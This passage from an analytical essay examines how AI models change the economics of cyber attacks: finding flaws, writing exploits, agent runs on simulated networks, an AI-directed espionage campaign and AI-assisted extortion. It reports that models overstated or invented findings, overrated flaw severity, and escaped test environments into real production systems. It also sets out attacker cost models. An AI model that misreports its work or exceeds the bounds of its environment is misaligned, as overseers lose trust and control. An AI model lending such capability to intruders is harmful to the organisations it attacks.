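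VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much less favourable. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It also put the number of repairs at just 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this figure against Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 629. It found that the dashboard included every repair that maintainers had released, while 217 was the number marked "fixed" in a separate public ledger.

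The low number of exploited flaws may mean that most of the flaws Anthropic reports are of little use to attackers. It could also mean that the programme is working, since Anthropic reports the flaws privately and attackers usually can't learn about them until a fix exists.

VulnCheck's evidence on the quality of reports is more damaging. Maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, published 34 reports from a scanning service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October. They rejected 19, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. At that rate, a maintainer has to read about four reports to find one real flaw. Curl is a single, heavily tested project, so other software may well contain more flaws. But an analysis cited by KIberblick also suggests that Claude overstates the severity of flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while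 maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, is sceptical too. He denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details, but he accepts that it finds many, some of them dangerous. VulnCheck likewise calls AI an effective tool for finding flaws. The 2024 view that models add little to discovery no longer has much support, even among Glasswing's critics.

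Judging which flaws matter is therefore the task that people still mostly do themselves, and AI has given them more of it to do. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, suspended its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest. It still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far.

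Attackers need much less of this judgement because one exploitable flaw is enough for them, whereas a maintainer has to deal with every credible report. An attacker can also test an exploit on a private copy of the software, where failure has almost no consequences. The shortage of reviewers that slows down Glasswing would therefore slow an attacker far less.

### Writing the exploit

Attackers gain little from AI when a free exploit already exists. AI helps more when a flaw has no public exploit, because writing one previously required a specialist and could take days or weeks.

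Anthropic reported in its May update that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of exploit writing whose development Anthropic supported. It also found that models already publicly available could find many flaws but were less effective at exploiting them. The number of flaws those models found would therefore have been a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the flaws.

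Once an exploit works, an attacker can run it as a script against thousands of machines without using the model again. AI therefore lowers F, the building cost in the earlier break-even formula. At Fang and colleagues' $8.80 per exploit, an attacker with 1,000 targets would pay less than a cent per target to have the exploit written. In this example, AI replaces the specialist who writes the exploit, and the script it produces is another conventional automated tool.

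### Why defenders share the gain

A developer can use the same models to search a program before releasing it, and one repair protects everybody who installs it. Developers usually also have the source code, which attackers may lack. An attacker has to find a flaw that the developer missed, which is harder if both use similar models, because they would find many of the same flaws.

Access has also favoured defenders so far. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June and said many existing partners were using the model to write fixes and check code before release. By August, customers could get the results of scans by the model's successor, Mythos 5, without direct access to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This advantage is temporary, because Anthropic expected in June that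 many other companies would have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months.

AI can write repairs quickly, but many of them are wrong. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the average repair took 45 minutes. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI agents repair the same flaws, and experts rejected 38 to 46 per cent of the repairs that had passed every automatic test. Some of these hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Even the more accurate systems in the contest got 16 to 21 per cent of their repairs wrong. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their fourth-placed system repaired 14 flaws, but Zhang and colleagues found that only about 23 per cent of the repairs it submitted were correct. Someone has to check repairs before millions of people install them, whereas an attacker's exploit only has to work on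 the victim's machine.

Companies that control their own code can repair flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's commercial scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Over a somewhat longer period, open-source maintainers repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source repairs usually depending on volunteers and a formal process for reporting flaws.

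### Why the speed of patching matters

A repair, or patch, protects only the machines it is installed on. Verizon examined critical flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. It found that organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of them in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

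The median organisation also had 50 per cent more of these flaws to deal with. If it had 100 in the first year and 150 in the second, it repaired 38 and then 39. This calculation is rough, because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations repaired about as many flaws as before while the total grew. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem in economic terms, with reports increasing while the capacity to act on them does not. *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the data behind Verizon's figures contained 527 million instances of known exploited flaws, 7.7 times as many as four years earlier.

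Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches started with an exploited flaw, and that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. It also reports that AI was helping attackers cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The 31 per cent includes exploits that people wrote without AI, so it indicates the importance of this entry point rather than AI's contribution to it. The data also predate Mythos Preview.

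Faster exploit writing makes slow patching more dangerous. Suppose an attacker starts writing an exploit on the day a flaw joins the government list, and the target organisation takes the median time of 43 days to finish its repairs. If the exploit takes 30 days to write, the attacker has 13 days to use it. If AI reduces the writing to one day, the attacker has 42 days. An organisation that finished its repairs in 20 days would have shut out the slower attacker, but the faster one would still have 19 days.

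Publishing a patch can help attackers because it shows them which code was faulty. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build working exploits from public clues such as patches. Developers often agree to keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but he argues that these agreements now offer less protection, so projects need to release fixes faster. The autonomous system that Google described in November 2026 also exploited flaws that already had patches.

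## Working inside a network and directing the operation

An exploit or a stolen password usually gets an attacker into one machine, which seldom holds what they want. The attacker then has to find a route to something valuable and get past each obstacle on the way. Every organisation lays out its network differently, and the result of one step determines what to try next. Results are often ambiguous. A refused login may mean a wrong password, a locked account or a faulty server, and each calls for a different response.

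Before language models, a human operator directed the attack inside a network. Scanners, exploit frameworks and file-copying scripts automated most of the work, while the operator read each tool's output and decided which tool to run next. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, real attacks require dozens of linked steps across many machines, which take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

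Some conventional software could also choose steps. In 2017 MITRE released Caldera, a program for testing defences that uses fixed rules to select an intruder's next action from a pre-written library. It can work without an operator if somebody has described in advance what each action requires and produces, but it has no action to select in an unfamiliar situation.

### Worms needed no operator where machines were alike

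The WannaCry ransomware worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days in May 2017. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so the same program worked, without changes, on every unpatched machine it could reach. NotPetya, a destructive worm, followed in June. Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that the worm took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

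No human operator could work that fast, and no AI agent has come close. The quickest published run through AISI's hardest cyber range took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about 420 times as long. The two networks are very different, so the ratio is only illustrative. Still, an attacker who wants to spread through thousands of near-identical machines has little reason to use a language model instead of a worm.

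The worms also left attackers with little control after release, because no operator was directing them. WannaCry checked whether a particular web address existed, and when a security researcher registered that address, most copies stopped spreading. The copies already in circulation could not adapt. NotPetya, which the British and American governments blamed on the Russian military, spread far beyond Ukraine and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. A worm infects whatever it can reach, so it does not suit a spy who wants the files of one ministry.

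### Long sequences on a simulated company network

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. Models ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Attackers employed operators largely to prevent such mistakes, so evidence that models had stopped making them would also be evidence that models could replace operators.

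AISI tests this with a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI has deliberately left a route through it.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts a March 2026 summary by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of AI models' progress on a simulated enterprise attack. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack, however.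 Performance fell sharply in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and in operations where several processes had to run at once. Defenders could also detect the models' activity fairly easily.

The share of steps a model completes can overstate how much of an attack it has done. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI reported that the best run at that time had completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. An expert would have needed about 6 hours for those steps, out of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole attack. The remaining steps were slower, so the model had done only about 43 per cent of the job as measured by human time.

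In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that Kimi K3, a downloadable model, had also finished the range.

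| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, downloadable, June | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3, downloadable, July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models by July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Small gains in reliability can produce large changes in the last column. If each step succeeds with the same probability q, independently of the others, a completion rate of 3 in 10 implies

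q³² = 0.3, so q ≈ 0.963

For 6 in 10 attacks to be completed, each step must succeed about 98.4% of the time. Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points would double the number of completed attacks.

The figures also suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If q had been 0.963 at every step, the average run would have completed about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its failures probably clustered at difficult points later in the sequence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a run's progress alone does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it could not sustain a long plan. An attacker could help with the first problem by supplying a better tool, but the second would require someone to direct the model.

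AISI priced a full run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $900 at the $45 an hour assumed earlier. None of those four models finished the range, so their prices are not directly comparable with the expert's. If a model that cost $85 per run finished three times in ten, each completed attack would cost about $283 on average. Runs may also become more expensive, since AISI found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations typically allow.

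Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, was sceptical of the April result because the model started inside an undefended network. AISI acknowledged the same limits and added that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

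### A harder network with no planted route

AISI answered that criticism with Zero Energy, its hardest range, which took five months to build. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and nobody had deliberately left a way through. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it.

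| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solved runs | No solved runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this with the five months that people had spent on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months went into building the test, not passing it. Wages give a better comparison. At $45 an hour, $168 pays for less than four hours of an expert's time, so a person would have to take over this hardened network within that time to be cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra. That seems very unlikely, since the much weaker network of The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours.

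Tests of separate skills had shown little sign of this difference between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on individual network attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra 100 per cent. Sol still failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A small difference on separate tasks can become the difference between success and failure over a whole operation, as with the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

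These results supersede the February account of long sequences, at least for networks that nobody is monitoring. The models had to plan an attack, link many steps and recover from failures without help. They also tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

Zero Energy provides less evidence about how an attacker gets in. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so they began much like an intruder who already has a foothold, although they had no login details. The range had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an attack. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models with fewer ways in but less to search. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so someone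 using the public versions would not necessarily get the same help.

Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because the two organisations tested different systems and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Given Irregular's finding, though, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy are not evidence that a model can break into any well-run company.

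Models have also reached real systems by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", since people had given them the goal and failed to contain them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of the summer's cases, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed login details. The incidents show that models can link steps on real systems as well as simulated ones, but not how often such attempts would succeed.

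### Agents and professionals on a live university network

Tests on cyber ranges compare models with estimates of how long people would take. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a study led by Stanford University, instead had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each participant's findings by how serious the flaws were and how much technical skill they required.

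ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real flaws, and 82 per cent of its reports were valid, which implies about two of its 11 reports were wrong. Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. The underlying language models were broadly similar, so much of ARTEMIS's advantage probably came from the software around the model.

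One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run and a more expensive version cost $59, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester. A useful comparison also depends on how many flaws each finds. If the cheaper version took ten hours to find nine real flaws, each flaw cost $20, and a professional would have to find 30 in the same time to match that. Somebody also has to check the agent's reports, so errors add to its cost. If a professional spent an hour dismissing each of the two false reports, the cost would rise to about $33 per real flaw, still much less than a person's.

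The professionals had some advantages that the price per flaw doesn't reflect. ARTEMIS reported more false positives than they did and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It missed one serious flaw that most of them found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. But ARTEMIS could pursue several leads at once, while a person had to choose between them.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The participants only had to find and demonstrate flaws, whereas a spy or thief has to keep going until they reach something of value. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent could do much of a professional tester's work by late 2025, but weaker evidence that it could run an attack against defenders trying to stop it.

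### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic reported the best-known case of AI directing a real operation. In September 2025 it detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got the model to do the work by falsely presenting it as defensive security testing. Anthropic said a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

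Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including exploring networks, finding and exploiting flaws, collecting login details, moving between machines and sorting the stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as what data to take and whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it.

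The tools were ordinary, mostly open-source programs that security testers already used. Guru and colleagues describe the model running these programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They conclude that the campaign stood out because an agent linked an ordinary range of techniques into one operation.

The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which a good operator would not do. For instance, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

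Outside experts questioned how much the case proved. Goodin (2025), in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, quoted security researchers who doubted that attackers could get so much reliable work from models that often failed or refused tasks for other users. Critics also noted the low success rate and complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other investigators would need to recognise the attack or check the account. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski accepted that the campaign was new in its volume and coordination, but stressed that its tools were unsophisticated.

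The criticism of the evidence is fair. Anthropic had the logs, made the estimate and sells the product, and nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the calculation. It is much easier to believe now than in November 2025 that a model could do this kind of work, because later models have completed whole simulated attacks without help. But this doesn't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent for this campaign.

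### What "80 to 90 per cent" counts

Anthropic said it based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. These measure how much the model did, but not how many hours of human work it replaced, because conventional tools would have done some of that work.

Suppose that scripts would have done a share s of the tactical work in an older campaign, leaving 1 − s to people. In the new campaign, AI does a share a, including the work it does by running scripts, and people do 1 − a. If the total amount of work stays the same, the share of people's former work that AI has taken over is

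H = (a − s) / (1 − s)

The table uses 85 per cent, the middle of Anthropic's range, for a.

| Share that scripts would have done anyway (s) | Share of people's former work that AI took over (H) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 25% |

The headline figure is consistent with AI taking over most of the operators' work or only a quarter of it. If Anthropic counted actions, s may have been high, since a scanner can perform thousands of actions in a minute. If it had counted the hours people would have needed, s would be lower, and the estimate would be closer to how much of the operators' work AI took over.

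The estimate also covers only "tactical" work. The attackers chose their targets and built the system through which the model worked, and neither job seems to count as tactical. Building that system may have taken skilled people weeks, but they could reuse it across 30 targets and in later campaigns, much as a programmer reuses a script.

The few decisions left to people may also have added up to many hours of work. If four to six decisions per campaign means four to six for each organisation, 30 targets required 120 to 180 decisions. At ten minutes each, including the time to check whether the model had invented something, they would have taken 20 to 30 hours. A team working entirely by hand would have needed far more time, so the saving was probably large.

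### The operator gives way and the tools stay

In the 2025 campaign and in more recent attacks, AI seems to have displaced operators rather than conventional tools. Attackers still ran the tools but needed fewer hours of skilled work for each intrusion.

The NCSC reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used agent software designed for authorised security tests, together with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools these agents run "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The weaknesses they exploited were not new either. The use of the tools had improved, because agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned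 from failures immediately and cost little to run.

The NCSC's evidence is in some ways stronger than the campaign Anthropic reported. It draws on incidents that organisations in several sectors reported to a government agency, it covers many attackers instead of one, and the NCSC does not sell the models. But the NCSC's public statement did not include staff hours or the number of attacks, so the size of the saving is unknown.

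Standard records of attacks are poorly suited to measuring how much AI directs an operation. Guru and colleagues note that the ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for directing a whole attack autonomously or for choosing the next move in real time. An investigator can record that an intruder scanned a network and copied a file, but not who or what decided that one should follow the other. Counts of techniques can therefore stay the same when AI takes over the operator's job. The low share of banned accounts that used AI for lateral movement is also not good evidence that human operators are safe from replacement, because the accounts date from before March 2026, when no model had yet completed The Last Ones.

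An agent may also let someone attempt an intrusion who could not previously run one or pay somebody else to do so. Such an attack is an additional one, not an existing one done with less human labour. The timing of the reported rise in attacks suggests that this effect matters. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later the NCSC was reporting one. If existing gangs had only used agents to save labour, the number of attacks would not have needed to rise.

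Newer models may also take over some of the toolmaker's work. In Zero Energy, the Astra models built or repaired tools when the available ones were not enough. These tools are still programs that perform fixed steps, so the attacker still uses conventional automation but may depend less on other people's programs.

### When a skilled operator is still worth paying

Defenders who respond to an attack could change who or what can carry it out most cheaply. The NCSC described the models' activity as noisy in both March and November 2026, although it warned that future software might put more emphasis on stealth. Irregular's tests also showed little improvement in evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, while Astra's scores for attacking networks and exploiting flaws rose to 100 per cent.

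An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent costs $168 per attempt and defenders stop it half the time. A skilled operator costs $900 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. With D again standing for the extra cost of a failure, the earlier formula gives

K_model = 168/0.5 + D × 0.5/0.5 = 336 + D

K_person = 900/0.8 + D × 0.2/0.8 = 1,125 + 0.25D

The agent is cheaper than a human operator as long as a failure costs less than about $1,050. That makes the agent the better choice against thousands of interchangeable victims, and the operator the better choice against one valuable network. An attacker could also let an agent do the quieter parts of the work and keep a person for the rest, but someone would have to follow the operation closely enough to know when to step in.

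Better evasion by the agent would remove much of the operator's advantage. If defenders stopped the agent only 20 per cent of the time, it would succeed as often as the operator and cost $915 less per success, however expensive a failure was.

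## Sorting stolen data, extortion and collecting money

Criminals who take over a network earn money only in the last stage of the attack, which combines five jobs. Conventional software automated the copying and locking of data long before language models, while people did most of the rest, if it was done at all.

| Task | Before language models | Published evidence of AI doing it |
|---|---|---|
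| Copying data | Scripts | Agents run ordinary copying programs |
| Locking systems | Encryption programs | Little, and attackers have little need for it |
| Reading what was taken | Keyword searches and some human reading | Several real cases, and a test against a conventional tool |
| Pressing the victim | People, often with standard ransom notes | One detailed case from 2025 |
| Turning the proceeds into usable money | Exchanges, launderers and other middlemen | Hardly any |

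### The cost of reading everything

Ransomware suits criminals partly because they don't have to read the files. Encryption works the same way on any file, and most victims want their files back. Many gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), gangs choose this data crudely, often threatening to release gigabytes that may or may not be sensitive.

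The paper explains this with a simple model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit

Because exploits are expensive, attackers tend to use what Herley calls scalable attacks, which make the same threat to every victim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model could read each victim's files and find what that person would pay most to protect, so an attack could be both widespread and tailored.

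They tested the reading on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a US energy company, and on scanned US government documents. The scripted baseline was a commercial tool that companies use to find sensitive data in their own files, plus text-recognition software for the scans.

| | Conventional tools | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found in the emails | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
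| Precision (share of finds that were real) | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
| Cost of searching the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |
| Social security numbers found in the scans | 142 | 708 |

The model found more passwords than the conventional tool, but cost 40 to 67 times as much to run on the emails. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model was the better choice only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. They assume that removing false alarms costs nothing, which favours the conventional tool because it raised more of them. In a smaller test on translated documents, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total, while the model's results varied by no more than 6 per cent.

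Another test had no real conventional equivalent. A model processed each employee's messages together and correctly identified that one of them was having an affair. Processing the whole collection this way cost several thousand dollars. At ten seconds per email, a person would need about 1,390 hours, which would cost $62,500 at the $45 an hour assumed earlier.

The model was therefore much cheaper than a person, yet Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Reading pays only if

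Δp × R > c

where Δp is the increase in the chance that the victim pays, R is the payment and c is the cost of reading. Suppose reading the files raises the chance of payment by one percentage point. If a company would pay $140,000, reading is worth $1,400, enough to hire a person for 31 hours. If a private individual would pay $500, it is worth only $5, or less than seven minutes of a person's time.

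If the model cost $3,000 for the 150 Enron employees, it cost $20 per person, which is also too much to spend on an individual victim. A price fall like the one from o1 to o3 would cut that to about $2.70, making it profitable to read an individual's files. The model replaces a human reader when the victim is a company, but nobody would have read an individual's files without it.

Some searches were much further from being profitable. One model searched a million random images from the web, at about a cent each, and found 12 containing real private financial information, or about one for every $830 spent. The experiments measured only whether a model could find secrets, not how much more a victim would pay as a result.

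### Models sorting data in real attacks

Three months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who was already treating victims individually. They used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data rather than encrypting their systems. Claude organised thousands of stolen records, used the victims' financial data to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited details about each victim. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Claude also compared ways to profit from each victim, such as extorting the organisation or selling its data.

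Anthropic concludes that AI can let one operator have the impact of a whole criminal team. In this case, a model did work that a gang would otherwise have given to an analyst and a negotiator, or skipped. But Anthropic does not report that any victim paid, so the case is not evidence that the model did this work as profitably as people would have.

Later evidence comes from the security company Gambit, which has investigated several operations that used AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who broke into six organisations in late June 2026. At one organisation, the operator asked Claude which databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and picked out the main working database and the store of client documents. The copying still relied on the database's ordinary backup function.

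Claude also tried to change the firewall settings at an Australian energy utility, and the firewall then became unreachable. A mistake like that can alert the victim before the attacker has anything to sell back.

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operation that needed much less reading. Agents took at least 600,000 unexpired payment card records from two companies. A script can sort card records because they have a regular format, and AI contributed mainly by breaking in. Sela estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on models for the whole campaign, or 2 to 3 cents per card. The $25 in the title is the average cost per target scanned, whether or not the attack succeeded. In one six-day period, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies. If each attack cost $25.46, the operator spent about $99 per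 compromised company.

Those costs are very low, but Sela does not say how much the operator earned from the cards. Someone still has to buy the stolen cards or be willing to use them.

A much-cited attack on the Mexican government provides less evidence about this stage than it seems to. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that a small group breached nine agencies and took 195 million identities and tax records. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* instead describes a single operator, whose AI tool produced nearly 2,600 reports at a pace that would normally require a team of analysts. SOCRadar explains that these reports analysed technical server data, such as configurations and login details. The tool was therefore helping an intruder research the network, and these accounts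 give no sign that it read citizens' records to find people to extort.

### Most victims refuse to pay

Attackers earn nothing from a well-chosen threat if the victim ignores it. Verizon found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims did not pay and the median payment fell about 7 per cent, from $150,000 to $139,875. Over the same period, ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44 to 48 per cent.

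Other sources give very different figures. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports data from Coveware, which helps extortion victims, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports estimates from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. *State of Ransomware 2026* is a survey by Sophos, a security company.

| Source | What it covers | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
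| Verizon | Ransomware victims, October 2024 to November 2025 | 31% | $139,875 |
| Coveware, in TechRadar | Extortion cases, third quarter of 2025 | 23% | $140,000 |
| Chainalysis, in Computing | Cryptocurrency payments, 2025 | 28.8% | Nearly $60,000 |
| Sophos | Organisations whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% | $769,000 |

Much of the variation probably comes from who is counted. Sophos, for example, bases its 48 per cent only on victims whose data was encrypted, and they have the strongest reason to pay.

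Victims pay less often when the attacker has only stolen data. In Coveware's cases, 19 per cent of such victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, and Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a record low of 15 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Victims can test a decryption key they have bought, but they have no way to confirm that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's view that paying to stop stolen data from spreading has "de minimis to zero utility".

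An attacker can use a model to read stolen files and make more precise threats to publish them, but the model can't make the attacker's promise to delete them more believable. This seriously weakens the argument that AI will make extortion more profitable.

However, Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) reports that the average payment rose 176 per cent to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of a few very large payments over stolen data. When most victims refuse to pay and a few pay large sums, attackers benefit from knowing which victim has the most damaging files. Nobody has shown, however, that AI helped attackers find these particular victims.

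### Why payment figures can't isolate AI

Verizon's figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and they end before most of the 2026 cases. Even in newer data, the median could fall while criminals' total income rises.

Suppose a gang attacks 100 large companies and 31 of them pay $150,000 each. AI then makes it worthwhile to attack 100 smaller companies as well, of which 31 pay $100,000 each. The median payment falls from $150,000 to $125,000, but the gang's income rises from $4.65 million to $7.75 million. The share of victims that refuse to pay stays at 69 per cent.

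Payments might have fallen further without AI. Sophos found that victims restored their data from backups in 66 per cent of cases involving encryption, 12 percentage points more than a year earlier. SecurityWeek reports that Coveware credits police, defenders and lawyers for the low payment rate. AI could have made extortion more effective even as these changes reduced payments. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar victims who faced demands prepared with and without AI.

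### Laundering, partners and police

Extortionists usually demand cryptocurrency, which someone then has to turn into money that is safe to spend. Hughes and colleagues count cashing out among the "boring" logistical jobs that criminals must automate before many of their businesses can grow. They found no market on the forums for AI services that do it. This may be because launderers mainly sell access to accounts and exchanges that will take dirty money, and their own willingness to risk prison. AI can save hours of thinking, but it does little to provide either of these.

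Criminals may open new routes when police close these ones. Arete's *August 2025 Ransomware Trends Data Insights* (2025) reports that after police action against the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in March 2025, its employees set up a successor called Grinex. Grinex soon received ransomware money, and the US Treasury sanctioned it that August. If a gang can launder only $1 million a month, cheaper break-ins will not raise its usable income above that.

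Criminals also have to trust one another. Many ransomware gangs rent their software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and give the gang a share of the ransom. Muncaster's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (2026) describes an affiliate of a gang called The Gentlemen who ran his own site for publishing stolen data. According to IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026), he used the gang's tools and negotiation channels against more than two dozen organisations, then kept the proceeds.

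AI could reduce this problem by letting one person do the whole job, as in the extortion case Anthropic reported. A solo operator doesn't have to share the money with a partner or risk being cheated by one. Double-crossing also affects victims, since paying one criminal gives no protection from another who has the same files. Coveware says victims are increasingly wary of what may happen after they pay. AI does not remove that doubt, and may well increase it if it brings in more unknown solo operators.

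### Whose work disappears

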